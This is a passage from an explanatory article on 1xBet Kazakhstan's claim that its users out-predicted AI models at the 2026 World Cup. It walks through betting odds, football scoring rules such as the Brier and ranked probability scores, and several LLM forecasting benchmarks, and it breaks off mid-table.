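# The 1xBet Kazakhstan comparison of human and AI predictions for the 2026 World Cup

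## What 1xBet Kazakhstan compared, and the tournament it concerned

In August 2026 the bookmaker 1xBet Kazakhstan reported that its most active users had predicted the 2026 FIFA World Cup better than leading AI models. 1xBet Kazakhstan is the Kazakh business of 1xBet, an international online betting brand. FIFA, football's governing body, holds the World Cup every four years for men's national teams. "Leading AI models" now almost always means large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

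An LLM is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. Further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. General-purpose LLMs have no component designed for football. When a user asks one who will win a match, it composes the answer from patterns in its training text, much as it would compose a recipe or a cover letter. Some chatbots can also search the web for the latest team news before answering.

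The 1xBet Kazakhstan comparison was one of many attempts to predict the 2026 World Cup with AI. The tournament was the first at which the public could ask ChatGPT for predictions from the opening match. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, during the previous World Cup, in Qatar, according to SuperSport's *AI replaces Paul the Octopus for 2026 World Cup tips* (2026). When asked in June 2026 who would win, ChatGPT and Claude chose Spain, the French chatbot Le Chat chose France, and the Chinese systems DeepSeek and Qwen chose Argentina. Chinese developers also added prediction features to Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax, according to China Daily's *World Cup predictions become new battleground for AI* (2026).

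Little is known about 1xBet Kazakhstan's comparison beyond the headline. No known public document identifies the AI models, the questions put to them or the dates of their answers. None explains who counted as a "most active" user, how many such users there were, which predictions counted, how the company scored them or how either side performed.

An academic paper on the same tournament shows how much detail such a document would normally contain. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) identifies its four entrants by version and setting: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok in its Expert Mode. For every match, all four followed the same routine of searching the web, forecasting and reflecting. These details matter because a name like "ChatGPT" covers several models of very different strength,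 and the free version without web search may give a different forecast from the paid one that takes minutes to search for injury reports. If readers are told only that "AI" lost, they cannot tell which model or version was tested.

### The bookmaker's interest

A bookmaker sets its odds slightly in its own favour, so customers as a group can expect to lose a small share of what they stake, and its income grows with the amount they bet. The most active users are, on most readings of the phrase, among its best customers. Announcing that they know football better than the most advanced AI flatters them and gives everyone else a reason to become more active.

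The claim may still be true. A bookmaker has a time-stamped record of every bet its customers place, which is better data for a comparison than most researchers get. But it also decides which comparison to run and whether to publish the result, and a betting company seems unlikely to announce that its keenest customers lost to a free chatbot. Choosing the "most active" users to represent humans could by itself skew the result. Other companies have an incentive to favour AI. The computer maker Lenovo and the video service Migu ran a Chinese contest that had the AI side ahead of the public, and Lenovo's own system was among the entrants.

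1xBet had made AI part of its marketing well before August. On 18 May 2026, a little over three weeks before the first match, the trade outlet Focus Gaming News published a 1xBet press release, *AI and Globe Cup 26* (2026), about using AI to analyse the tournament. The release calls the event "Globe Cup 26", presumably to avoid FIFA's trademarks. For it, the company put the same questions to five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Copilot and Claude. It advised readers to use AI to support their analysis of a match, not to replace their own judgement. Nothing connects this exercise to the August comparison, so the AI side that lost in August may not have been the same five chatbots.

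On 9 July, with the tournament in its last stages, the Nigerian site P.M. News republished the text under a staff byline in *AI and Globe Cup 26* (Adesina, 2026). It appeared in a section called "1xBet Win 26", beside a banner linking to the company's Nigerian betting site. A reader there would have had some trouble telling whether it was news or advertising, which is a reason for care with claims that reach the public through sports media.

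In between, 1xBet ran an advertisement in a Gambian newspaper, The Point's *Responsible Betting* (2026), dated 26 June. The company warned users about fraudulent bots and pointed out that AI cannot foresee a red card or a player's mistake, or take the risk out of betting. It advised them to treat AI as an assistant and never as a source of certain results. This advice is sound, but it also suits the company, since customers who believe that software can predict results have less reason to enjoy predicting them themselves. The August announcement goes further by placing the user's own judgement ahead of AI's.

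The 1xBet brand also appears on a prediction contest in basketball. FIBA's *1XBET Game Predictor*, on the world federation's website, invites fans to pick the winner of each game and guess the margin of victory for extra points. Players can change their picks until the game starts, and a leaderboard ranks them. A button next to the rules links to 1xBet's website. The contest is free to enter and produces one clear prediction per player per game. Betting records are quite different because they involve odds.

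### The tournament

The 2026 World Cup took place in the United States, Canada and Mexico from 11 June to 19 July. It was the largest so far, with 48 teams, up from 32 at the previous tournament. It had 12 groups and 104 matches over 39 days, according to *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a study that followed six models through the event.

The tournament had 104 matches, 72 in the group stage and 32 in the knockout rounds. Each of the twelve groups had four teams, which played each other once, making six matches per group. A win earned three points and a draw one. The top two teams in each group and the eight best third-placed teams advanced to the knockout rounds. These 32 teams played 16 matches in the first round, and the following rounds had eight, four and two matches. The losing semi-finalists then played for third place, and the winners played in the final. Spain,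 France, Argentina and England reached the semi-finals, and Spain beat Argentina 1–0 in the final.

Predicting the group stage is a different task from predicting the knockout rounds. All 72 group fixtures were known months ahead, so a hobby project reported in *How the five AIs actually did* (2026) could collect predictions for the whole group stage from five AI models and one football fan before the tournament began. Predicting the knockout rounds that early also requires guessing which teams will play. A forecaster who fills in the entire bracket in June and puts Germany in the quarter-finals is predicting a match that may never happen, and one early mistake can make several later predictions wrong.

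The date of a prediction therefore matters. A person who bets match by match can see every earlier result first. These results were easy to follow in Kazakhstan, where *ЧМ-2026* (Ахмадов, 2026) gave readers of the news site Tengrinews the scores, group tables, qualifying permutations and top scorers, all in local time. A chatbot that answered once, before the opening match, had none of this information. If 1xBet Kazakhstan compared such answers with bets from July, the users had an extra month of information, and their lead would be weak evidence of better judgement.

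The opposite error is also possible, because a model with web search can look up the score of a match that is already over. Wang and colleagues point out that most tests of AI forecasting have this weakness, since they use past events and then have to rule out that the model remembers the answer. Their own study avoided the problem by collecting forecasts before the matches. In a trustworthy comparison, both the users and the models must make their predictions before kick-off. Pre-match betting already holds users to that deadline, but the bookmaker has to impose it on the models deliberately.

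Kazakhstan played in the qualifying competition, against Wales among others, but did not get through. The Kazakh users therefore could not back their own country at the tournament, a habit that distorts the predictions of fans everywhere.

### Outcomes, draws and extra time

Football predictions are usually about a match's outcome. Bookmakers write the three possible outcomes as 1X2, where 1 is a win for the first-named team, X is a draw and 2 is a win for the second. In league football the first-named team plays at home. At a World Cup only the host countries have a home, so Ding and colleagues use the more neutral terms team-A win, draw and team-B win. Someone who picks among the three at random, with equal chances, will be right a third of the time on average.

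Draws make football hard to predict. Goals are rare, and a much stronger team can attack for 90 minutes without scoring more than its opponent. At the 2018 and 2022 World Cups, a little over a fifth of all matches were level after 90 minutes. In 2026, Spain, the eventual champions, drew with Cape Verde, and Belgium drew with Iran. In *12个国产AI猜了100场球*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) describes how draws come about. The favourites may waste their chances, or the weaker side may pack its defence and deliberately slow the game down. In the group stage, a single point can be enough for a team, and then neither side has much reason to take risks. A forecaster can therefore correctly identify the better team and still get the outcome wrong.

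Every knockout match must have a winner. If the scores are level after 90 minutes plus stoppage time, the teams play 30 minutes of extra time, and if they are still level, a penalty shoot-out decides the match. Germany and the Netherlands both went out of the 2026 tournament on penalties, while Brazil lost to Norway without a shoot-out.

Whether a prediction for Germany's last match was correct depends on the rule used to grade it. Bets on the match outcome ordinarily count only the first 90 minutes and stoppage time. Struct reproduces the terms of one prediction-market contract on a Kazakhstan match in June 2026, which state this rule. Under it, Germany's match was a draw, because it went to extra time. Many prediction games instead ask which team goes through, with no option to choose a draw, and the correct answer was then Germany's opponent.

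Grading knockout matches on the score after 90 minutes matters for a comparison between people and chatbots because it affects 32 of the 104 matches. People who bet on 1X2 know they can pick a draw, but a chatbot asked "Who will win, Germany or their opponents?" will usually name one of the two teams. If a knockout match goes to extra time, that answer is graded as wrong because the score was level after 90 minutes, while users who picked a draw are right. The two sides would then have been answering different questions. A few such matches could be enough to separate them, since each match changes the share of correct predictions by just under one percentage point.

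### Decimal odds

Bookmakers express their prices as odds. Decimal odds are the amount a winning bet pays back for each unit staked, including the stake. For example, 1xBet offered odds of 2.30 on Wales both leading at half-time and winning their 2025 qualifying match against Kazakhstan, according to a betting page on the football website Goal. A customer who staked 1,000 tenge would receive 2,300 tenge if the bet won, a profit of 1,300, and would lose the 1,000 if it did not.

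Odds also imply a probability. The inverse of 2.30 is 0.4348, so a bettor would break even in the long run if Wales did this in 43.48% of such matches. Goal's tipster gives that figure as the market's estimate but puts the true chance nearer to 50%. If the chance really is 50%, the bet would return an average of 0.50 × 2.30 = 1.15 for every 1 staked, a gain of 15%.

The figure of 43.48% slightly overstates the probability implied by the market, because the odds include the bookmaker's margin. In a hypothetical match with odds of 1.60 on the first team, 4.00 on the draw and 6.00 on the second team, the inverses are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.167. These add up to about 1.042, while true probabilities would add up to 1. The extra 0.042 is the margin. Dividing each inverse by the total removes it and gives implied probabilities of 60%, 24% and 16%. The first team is the favourite because it has the lowest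 odds.

The same invented match shows why a bet is a poor stand-in for a prediction. Suppose a user thinks the bookmaker has underrated the second team, and that its real chance of winning is 20%. The user still considers a win for the first team by far the most likely outcome. But the sensible bet is on the second team, because by the user's estimate it returns an average of 0.20 × 6.00 = 1.20 for every 1 staked, even though it loses four times out of five. If 1xBet Kazakhstan inferred its users' predictions from their bets, it would have recorded this user as predicting a win for the second team.

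A user who always backs the favourite can be right most of the time and lose money on average. If the odds are 1.60 and the favourite's true chance of winning is 60%, the average return is 0.60 × 1.60 = 0.96 of the stake, a loss of 4%. The company's most active users may therefore have predicted the World Cup better than the chatbots did and still lost money on their bets.

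## How football predictions are scored

The claim that one side "predicted better" than another means little without a stated scoring rule. The usual rules for football count correct outcomes, give points for exact scores or for a correct tournament bracket, or measure how good a forecaster's probabilities were. These rules can rank the same entrants differently.

### Hit rate and draws

Hit rate is the share of matches whose outcome a forecaster predicted correctly. It needs only one pick per match, so it can be used to score bettors, fans and chatbots. The six models that Wang and colleagues followed through the 2026 World Cup averaged 63.9%. Predicting the tournament's most common outcome for every match would have given 45.2%.

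Hit rate does not measure confidence. If one forecaster gives the stronger team a 90% chance of winning and another gives it 55%, both have picked that team and get the same credit if it wins.

It also gives forecasters a reason to avoid draws, although draws are common. Wang and colleagues counted 27 in the 104 matches, or 26%. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), a study of seven LLMs at the same tournament, reports a rate of 27.9%, which corresponds to 29 matches. Both sets of researchers meant to use the score after 90 minutes, so they probably graded a couple of knockout matches differently.

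To get as many outcomes right as possible, a forecaster should pick the most probable of the three outcomes in every match. The three probabilities add up to 100%, so a draw can be the most probable only if its chance is above one third, which rarely happens. When two teams are evenly matched, a draw might have a 27% chance and each team a 36.5% chance of winning. A draw is even less likely when one team is much stronger. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, a 2026 analysis of betting odds, notes that draws tend to be longshots, meaning outcomes that are unlikely according to the odds.

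Predicting draws as often as they occur is therefore a small mistake under this rule. A forecaster who picks a draw in 26 evenly matched games with the probabilities above will be right about 7 times on average, compared with about 9.5 times for picking either team. However, a forecaster who never predicts a draw could get at most 77 of the tournament's 104 matches right, or 74%, because 27 were draws.

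Statistical models also tend to predict few draws. In *Combining Machine Learning and Human Experts to Predict Match Outcomes in Football* (2020), three of the four models tested predicted none of the 75 draws in the test matches, and the fourth predicted 26.5% of them. A chatbot that predicts few draws may likewise be picking sensibly.

### Points for exact scores

In many prediction games, entrants predict the score and earn fewer points if they get only the outcome right. AIWC26, a contest on Max Glenister's blog, used this format for the 72 group matches. An exact score earned 3 points, the correct outcome alone earned 1, and anything else earned none (Glenister, 2026, *Five AIs predict the World Cup*).

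Five AI models received the same prompt, which asked for all 72 scores. A football fan entered as "Human 1.0". The seventh entrant, the Ranking Bot, was a twenty-line program that used only FIFA's April world rankings. It predicted a 1–1 draw if two teams were within ten places of each other, and otherwise a 2–1 win for the higher-ranked team. Glenister published the predictions before the opening match, except the fan's, which arrived about 20 minutes after kick-off. The fan said he had written them down beforehand.

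The final table in *How the five AIs actually did* lists exact scores and other correct outcomes separately. Adding the two gives each entrant's total number of correct outcomes.

| Entrant | Points | Exact scores | Outcome only | Total outcomes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67 | 10 | 37 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 64 | 9 | 37 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62 | 8 | 38 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 62 | 10 | 32 | 42 |
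| Ranking Bot | 59 | 7 | 38 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52 | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Human 1.0 | 52 | 6 | 34 | 40 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash beat the Ranking Bot by 62 points to 59, although it got fewer outcomes right (42 against 45). It predicted three more exact scores and got only the outcome right in six fewer matches. If an exact score had been worth 2 points instead of 3, the two would have tied on 52.

Predicting close to the right number of draws also helped little. The group stage had 20 draws. GPT-5.5 predicted 21, closer than any other entrant, but only 6 of those matches were draws. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 13 and also got 6 right. The fan expected the new format to produce many draws and predicted 24. He and GPT-5.5 finished with the fewest correct outcomes.

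For the knockout rounds, the contest switched to 3 points for the exact score after 90 minutes and 2 for the correct winner, and entrants could no longer pick a draw as the result. OMGMOG, the blog's results site, shows that the fan, joint last in the group stage, came first in the round of 16 with 15 points to the Ranking Bot's 12. OMGMOG's *AI vs AI World Cup 2026 sweepstake* (2026) lists him as joint last again in the quarter-finals. All seven entrants earned points in all four quarter-finals, so exact scores alone decided the order, and Gemini 3.5 Flash won with three of them. Results from rounds of only eight and four matches are very weak evidence of skill.

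Schröder and colleagues used a different scale, with 5 points for the exact score, 2 for the correct goal difference and 1 for the correct outcome. This can change which prediction a forecaster should make. If the evenly matched teams from the earlier example each score at random, at an average of 1.25 goals per match, the most likely score is 1–1, with a chance of 12.8%, while a 1–0 win for a given team has a chance of 10.3%. Under the AIWC26 rule, predicting 1–0 earns 0.57 points on average and 1–1 earns 0.53. Under the 5–2–1 rule, 1–0 earns 0.88 and 1–1 earns 0.92. A correct draw prediction always has the correct goal difference, zero, so it earns at least 2 points.

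In this example 1–1 is the most likely score even though either team is more likely to win than to draw. Schröder and colleagues saw the same pattern in their models' answers. When the models could search the web, the most likely score and the most likely outcome did not match in about 16% to 20% of forecasts, and the researchers did not treat this as a logical error. If someone asks a chatbot for a score and then grades the outcome, an answer of "1–1" would count as a draw, though the chatbot may give a higher probability to a win for one of the teams.

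### Points for a whole tournament

In a bracket contest, entrants predict the whole path to the final. Shianifar and Faiud (2026) tested ten AI assistants this way in *AI World Cup 2026*. Their benchmark is separate from the similarly named AIWC26. Each assistant received the same prompt and data and made one forecast before the tournament, which it could not revise later. Each forecast included scores for the 72 group matches, the final order of every group, a complete knockout bracket and the top four teams. The researchers entered the prompts by hand through the ordinary consumer products.

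The points came from three parts:

- **Group matches:** 5 points for the exact score, 3 for the outcome, 2 for the winning team and 1 for the goal difference, all added together. An exact 2–1 was worth 11 points. Predicting 1–0 when the same team won 2–1 was worth 6. A draw earned no points for a winning team, so even an exact one was worth only 9.
- **Group tables:** 5 points for the group winner, 5 for the correct top two in either order, 3 for each team that qualified and 2 for each team in its exact position.
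- **Knockout rounds:** 2 points for each correct team in the round of 32, 4 in the round of 16, 6 in the quarter-finals, 8 in the semi-finals and 12 in the final. The champion was worth another 20, the runner-up 10, third place 8 and fourth place 5.

| Assistant | Total | Group matches | Group tables | Knockout | Group outcomes right (of 72) | Champion picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 744 | 254 | 248 | 242 | 42 | Spain |
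| GPT-5.5 | 717 | 261 | 264 | 192 | 45 | Brazil |
| Gemini | 699 | 259 | 248 | 192 | 44 | France |
| Qwen 3.7 | 687 | 270 | 221 | 196 | 42 | Argentina |
| DeepSeek | 599 | 247 | 246 | 106 | 42 | Brazil |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 591 | 268 | 255 | 68 | 46 | Argentina |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 568 | 246 | 248 | 74 | 43 | France |
| Perplexity | 552 | 257 | 257 | 38 | 42 | Brazil |
| Perplexity Pro | 530 | 270 | 260 | 0 | 42 | Brazil |
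| Grok | 496 | 257 | 239 | 0 | 42 | France |

GPT-5.5 Thinking won with 744 points and was the only assistant to pick Spain as champion. It finished 27 points ahead of GPT-5.5, so it would have won even without the 20 points for picking the champion. But it tied with five others for the fewest correct group-stage outcomes, with 42 of 72. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most, with 46 (63.89%), and came sixth.

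The knockout points almost entirely determined the ranking. Shianifar and Faiud calculated the correlation between each part of the score and the total. A correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers rise together in a straight line and about 0 when they have no linear relationship. It was 0.986 for the knockout points and 0.055 for the group-match points.

The knockout rounds were worth at most 275 of roughly 1,340 points under the published formula, but they separated the assistants more than the group matches did because scores varied more. The assistants' knockout scores ranged from 0 to 242, while their group-match scores all lay between 246 and 270.

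The two zeros are hard to reconcile with the formula. Perplexity Pro must have named at least 15 of the teams that qualified to earn 260 points for its group tables. If those teams also appeared in its bracket, they should have earned it at least 30 knockout points. Perhaps its bracket did not match its group tables, or the scoring program could not read the bracket properly. Shianifar and Faiud acknowledge that the benchmark partly tests whether an assistant can follow a demanding output format. Some of the spread in knockout points may therefore reflect how well the assistants followed that format, which would make the 0.986 less informative about football.

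AIWC26 covered the same 72 group matches, so the two contests can be compared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 47 outcomes right in AIWC26 and 46 in the 1xBet comparison, and finished first in one contest and sixth in the other. GPT-5.5 got 40 right in AIWC26 and 45 in the 1xBet comparison, so the prompt, the settings or chance can shift one model's result by several matches. Neither contest ran its models repeatedly to measure how much their answers vary.

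Scoring match predictions separately from questions about the whole tournament avoids some of these problems. LLM-SoccerArena does this and gives 5 points for each correct answer to a tournament question, according to the University of Cologne, where one of the project's researchers works.

Wang and colleagues tested how the scoring design affects the rankings. Six models predicted seven things about every match, including the outcome, the exact score and whether both teams would score. The researchers then scored the same predictions in five ways. Claude came first in three, GPT in one and Seed, a Chinese model, in one. Two of the five covered the first and second halves of the tournament separately, so the scoring arithmetic explains only some of the changes. The daily index shows the effect of the arithmetic more clearly. For each match day, the researchers set the best model's score to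 100 and scaled the others in proportion, then averaged the results over the 34 days. Claude, which had the most points overall, fell to fifth on this index because much of its lead came from a few very good days.

### Scores for probabilities

A forecaster can also state how likely each outcome is. Before Brazil played Norway in the round of 16, one of the models studied by Ding and colleagues gave a 55% chance of a Brazil win, 25% of a draw and 20% of a Norway win. Hit rate counts this only as a prediction that Brazil will win, while a score for probabilities uses all three numbers.

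The most common one is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. For each outcome, take the stated probability and subtract 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it did not. Then square the three differences and add them up:

Brier score = (p_win − o_win)² + (p_draw − o_draw)² + (p_loss − o_loss)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 2, and a forecast that gives each outcome a probability of one third scores 0.667. If Brazil had won, the forecast would have scored (0.55 − 1)² + 0.25² + 0.20² = 0.305. A draw would have given 0.55² + (0.25 − 1)² + 0.20² = 0.905. Norway won 2–1, so the score was 0.55² + 0.25² + (0.20 − 1)² = 1.005.

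That is worse than an even three-way guess, but it does not show that the forecast was bad. Events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five, and only a long series of matches can show whether they do.

The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chances are 55%, 25% and 20%, stating them gives an average score of 0.55 × 0.305 + 0.25 × 0.905 + 0.20 × 1.005 = 0.595. A forecaster who gives Brazil 100% scores 0 when Brazil wins and 2 otherwise, for an average of 0.45 × 2 = 0.90. Misstating the probabilities raises the average score by the sum of the squared gaps between the stated and true values, so no other forecast does better on average than the true one. Statisticians call such a score proper. The honest and exaggerated forecasts get the same hit rate, because both pick Brazil.

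Football researchers often use the ranked probability score instead. It treats the outcomes as a scale with the draw in the middle, and compares the probability of a win, and of a win or a draw, with the actual result.

Ranked probability score = ½ × [(p_win − o_win)² + (p_win + p_draw − o_win − o_draw)²]

For the Brazil forecast, the running totals are 0.55 and 0.80. A perfect forecast would have totals of 1 and 1 if Brazil wins, 0 and 1 if the match is a draw, and 0 and 0 if Brazil loses. Some authors leave out the halving, which doubles every score but does not change any ranking.

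| Result for Brazil | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.305 | 0.12 |
| Draw | 0.905 | 0.17 |
| Loss | 1.005 | 0.47 |

The two scores differ mainly in how they rate a draw. In the Brier score the outcomes have no order, so this forecast scores almost as badly for a draw as for a loss. The small difference arises only because the forecast gave the draw 25% and the loss 20%. In the ranked probability score, a draw is one step from the predicted win and a loss is two, so the forecast scores nearly as well for a draw as for a win.

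Anthony Constantinou and Norman Fenton argued for this ordering in 2012. If a team leads by one goal, its opponent needs one more goal for a draw and two more for a win, so for the leading team a draw is closer to a win than a loss is. In one of their invented matches, the home team wins after one forecast gave it a 57% chance of a win, 33% of a draw and 10% of a loss, and another gave it 60%, 20% and 20%. Constantinou and Fenton preferred the first forecast because it put more probability near the actual result. The first forecast has the better, lower ranked probability score, 0.097 against 0.100, but the second has the better Brier score, 0.240 against 0.304.

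Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, objected that one result can't show which forecast was better, because that depends on the true probabilities. If a team has a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of drawing, a forecast that gives it a 100% chance of winning is wrong even if the team wins. A score should be judged by how quickly it identifies the better forecaster over many matches. In Wheatcroft's simulations, one set of forecasts matched the true probabilities exactly. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened, identified that set faster than the Brier score or the ranked probability score.

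This is a good argument against treating a draw as half right when the aim is to test probabilities. It is less decisive for choosing between real forecasters, since none of them knows the true probabilities and, as Wheatcroft acknowledges, proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently. In practice, the logarithmic score also gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who assigned 0% to an outcome that happens, so one careless answer from a chatbot could ruin its whole record.

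Serious forecasters usually differ little on any of these scales. In *Modeling outcomes of soccer matches* (2018), the ranked probability scores on the test matches ran from about 0.20 to 0.23. One model had a worse ranked probability score than another, 0.2128 against 0.2080, but a better hit rate, 51.9% against 50.5%. Ding and colleagues' results from the 2026 World Cup show a similar reversal. Claude's hit rate of 66.4% was two matches behind ChatGPT and Grok, both on 68.3%, but its Brier score of 0.4705 was the best of the four models, ahead of Grok's 0.4706 and ChatGPT's 0.4729.

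Stated probabilities can also be used to check calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. In AIWC26, each model stated how confident it was in its predicted outcome. GPT-5.5 averaged 64% confidence and was right 56% of the time, so it was overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 45% and was right 65% of the time. *How the five AIs actually did* credits the two Claude models' success partly to their honesty about uncertainty, but stated confidence did not affect the scores in that contest, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap between confidence and results of the five models.

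A bet does not record how likely the user thought the outcome was. Unless 1xBet Kazakhstan also asked its users for probabilities, it could not have calculated a Brier score for them, and it would have had no human probabilities to compare with any the chatbots gave.

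## How chatbots arrive at a match prediction

A chatbot predicts a match in response to a prompt, the text that sets the question. In a fair contest, the organiser saves the chatbot's answer before kick-off.

The forecast for Brazil against Norway, scored in the previous section, illustrates the process. About 24 hours before the match, Ding and colleagues told the model that it was in a research study with virtual money and should not refuse. Their prompt named the fixture, instructed the model to search the web, and asked for three probabilities, a bet of up to $100, its reasoning and links to sources. The model gave Brazil a 55% chance of winning and bet $40 on it. It cited Brazil's deeper squad, but added that Norway's two star players and good record against Brazil made an upset possible.

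After Norway won, the researchers gave the model the score and asked what it had missed. Its answer included Norway's record against Brazil, which it had already mentioned before the match. When asked to explain a prediction, a chatbot generates more text, which may not describe how it reached the prediction.

### What the model is told

For LLM-SoccerArena, a joint project of researchers in Munich, Cologne and Paderborn, Schröder and colleagues wrote prompts that gave the competition, stage, kick-off time, teams and venue, and whether the match was a knockout tie, but left out recent results, rankings, injuries and odds. Each model had to return probabilities for the result after 90 minutes, an average number of goals for each team, the most likely score, its confidence and a short reason.

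Every model answered under two conditions. In the closed-book condition, the prompt banned web searches and told the model to rely on the match details and its own knowledge of football. In the open-book condition, the model could search for current information. The rest of the prompt was the same, so a difference in accuracy between the two conditions measures the value of web access.

The researchers also varied the order of the questions, with one version of the prompt asking for the score first and the other for the probabilities first. Each model made forecasts at the start of the tournament stage, 24 hours before kick-off, and 2 hours before. In total, the seven models made 8,736 forecasts across 104 matches.

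By contrast, WorldCup Arena gave its six models a great deal of information. For each match, Wang and colleagues listed the venue, its altitude, the expected weather, the referee and both coaches. They also provided a file on each team with its squad, the players' market values, four years of results and recent news. Daily updates added match reports and injuries, and the files for all 48 teams grew from about 620,000 characters to nearly 1.2 million by the end. The models could also search the web.

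The prompt also included a bookmaker's handicap line, which gives the weaker team an imaginary head start. With a head start of 1.5 goals, for example, a bet on the favourite succeeds only if that team wins by at least two. The line therefore identifies the bookmaker's favourite before the model has searched for anything.

### From information to probabilities

An LLM writes a probability such as "55%" the same way it writes the rest of its answer. It may do some arithmetic first, especially if it reasons at length before replying, but its numbers need not come from one consistent calculation.

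LLM-SoccerArena found a clear sign of this. Before the tournament, it asked each model for every team's chance of reaching the semi-finals. Exactly four teams reach them, so the 48 probabilities should add up to 4, but in several forecasts they did not. Probabilities calculated by simulating the tournament many times and counting the semi-finalists would always add up to 4.

The order of the questions had almost no effect on accuracy. The average Brier scores for the two versions of the prompt differed by 0.0008, well within the range of chance. Asking for probabilities first raised the share of predicted scores that were draws by about 4 percentage points, so small changes in wording can change individual picks without improving the forecasts overall.

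Models' stated reasons are also weak evidence of what influenced their forecasts. In Ding and colleagues' study, Claude mentioned the betting market in every forecast and Gemini in only 12%. But all four models' probabilities of a win for the first-named team correlated closely with the odds, at between 0.97 and 0.99. Gemini may have read the odds without mentioning them, or it may have reached similar numbers from the same facts about the teams.

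### Whether web search helps

LMU Munich's *FIFA World Cup* (2026) lists what a model with web access ought to check: injuries, line-ups, recent form, changes of manager, past meetings between the teams and betting odds. The models' written reasons suggest that they looked for this information. Open-book answers mentioned recent form more often than closed-book answers by 68 percentage points, odds by 60 points, and injuries or line-ups by 53 points.

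Search improved the forecasts a little. Twenty-four hours before kick-off, the average Brier score was 0.535 without search and 0.512 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is 0.004 to 0.040, so search probably helped, but the true benefit could be very small.

Closed-book models scored 0.132 better than an even three-way guess, and search added another 0.023. Most of the models' information about a match therefore came from training, which is plausible because the relative strength of national teams, such as Brazil and Haiti, changes little from month to month. The gain from search is still useful, because 0.023 is roughly the average penalty for mistakenly moving 11 percentage points of probability from one team to the other.

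Models with web access did not always use it. The researchers detected a search in 84.5% of open-book forecasts, and one model searched in fewer than half of its own. Searching also did not always improve the forecast. Qwen searched often and gained almost nothing, while GPT-5.5 gained the most, about 0.035. *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark of 13 systems with a nearly identical name, found no reliable gain from search.

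The final results of LLM-SoccerArena were close. The table gives each model's averages for forecasts made 24 hours before kick-off, combining those made with and without search. Points follow the 5–2–1 rule described in the previous section.

| Model | Brier score | Points per match |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.506 | 1.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.517 | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.520 | 1.27 |
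| Grok 4.3 | 0.524 | 1.19 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.527 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.528 | 1.25 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.546 | 1.17 |

Gemini gave the best probabilities and GPT-5.5 scored the most points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 21 pairs of models differed significantly in Brier score. For a football forecast, turning on web search may matter about as much as choosing a different model.

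### One forecast or a new one before each match

Shianifar and Faiud tested ten assistants, each of which made a single forecast before the tournament. On average, they got 59.7% of the 72 group-stage outcomes right. The six models in WorldCup Arena, which made a new prediction before every match, averaged 64.4% on the same matches, a difference of between three and four matches. Timing may not explain the difference, because the two studies used different models and prompts, and forecasting a whole tournament at once is harder than predicting one match.

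LLM-SoccerArena tested timing more directly by having the same models forecast the same matches three times. With search, the average Brier score improved by 0.0054 between the start of the stage and the day before the match, and by only another 0.0021 in the last 22 hours. Late news about line-ups and injuries apparently did little to improve the forecasts.

Forecasting early is a much greater disadvantage in the knockout rounds, where the forecaster must also guess the fixtures. This problem didn't affect the LLM-SoccerArena models' forecasts for individual matches, because the researchers asked for knockout forecasts only after they knew the pairings.

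Questions about the whole tournament can still be easy if the answers depend on the general strength of teams. Each of the seven LLM-SoccerArena models answered such questions under four combinations of search access and question order, which produced 28 sets of answers. The models named the correct group winner 91.1% of the time. All 28 sets had the right winner for ten of the twelve groups, but all of them picked Portugal to win Group K, which Colombia won.

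The champion was harder to predict. Eighteen of the 28 predictions were for France and five were for Spain. LMU Munich reported on 12 June that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both favoured Spain. If the settings had made no difference, those two models alone would have produced eight predictions for Spain. Whether a statement such as "ChatGPT predicted Spain" is true may therefore depend on the version of the prompt.

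### Seven predictions for every match

WorldCup Arena (six models) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. All of them used the highest reasoning setting available and their own provider's web search. Before each match, they answered seven questions about the first 90 minutes and stoppage time. Two were the outcome and the exact score. The others asked:

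- which side would win after applying the handicap;
- who would be ahead at half-time and at full-time, a single question with nine possible answers;
- whether the match would have more or fewer than 2.5 goals;
- whether both teams would score;
- whether the total number of goals would be odd or even.

Six models made 4,494 predictions in total. Each answered seven questions about each of the 104 matches, which gave 4,368 predictions. Another 72 named the group winners, and 54 concerned the tournament as a whole, including the champion, finalists and semi-finalists.

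The next table compares the models' average accuracy with the accuracy of a majority vote among them and of a simple rule. For the outcome and the handicap, the rule was to always back the team favoured by the bookmaker's handicap line. "Most common answer" means always giving the answer that turned out to be most frequent at this tournament, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Question | Points | Average of six models | Majority vote | Simple rule |
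|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 2 | 63.9% | 65.4% | 64.4% (favourite) |
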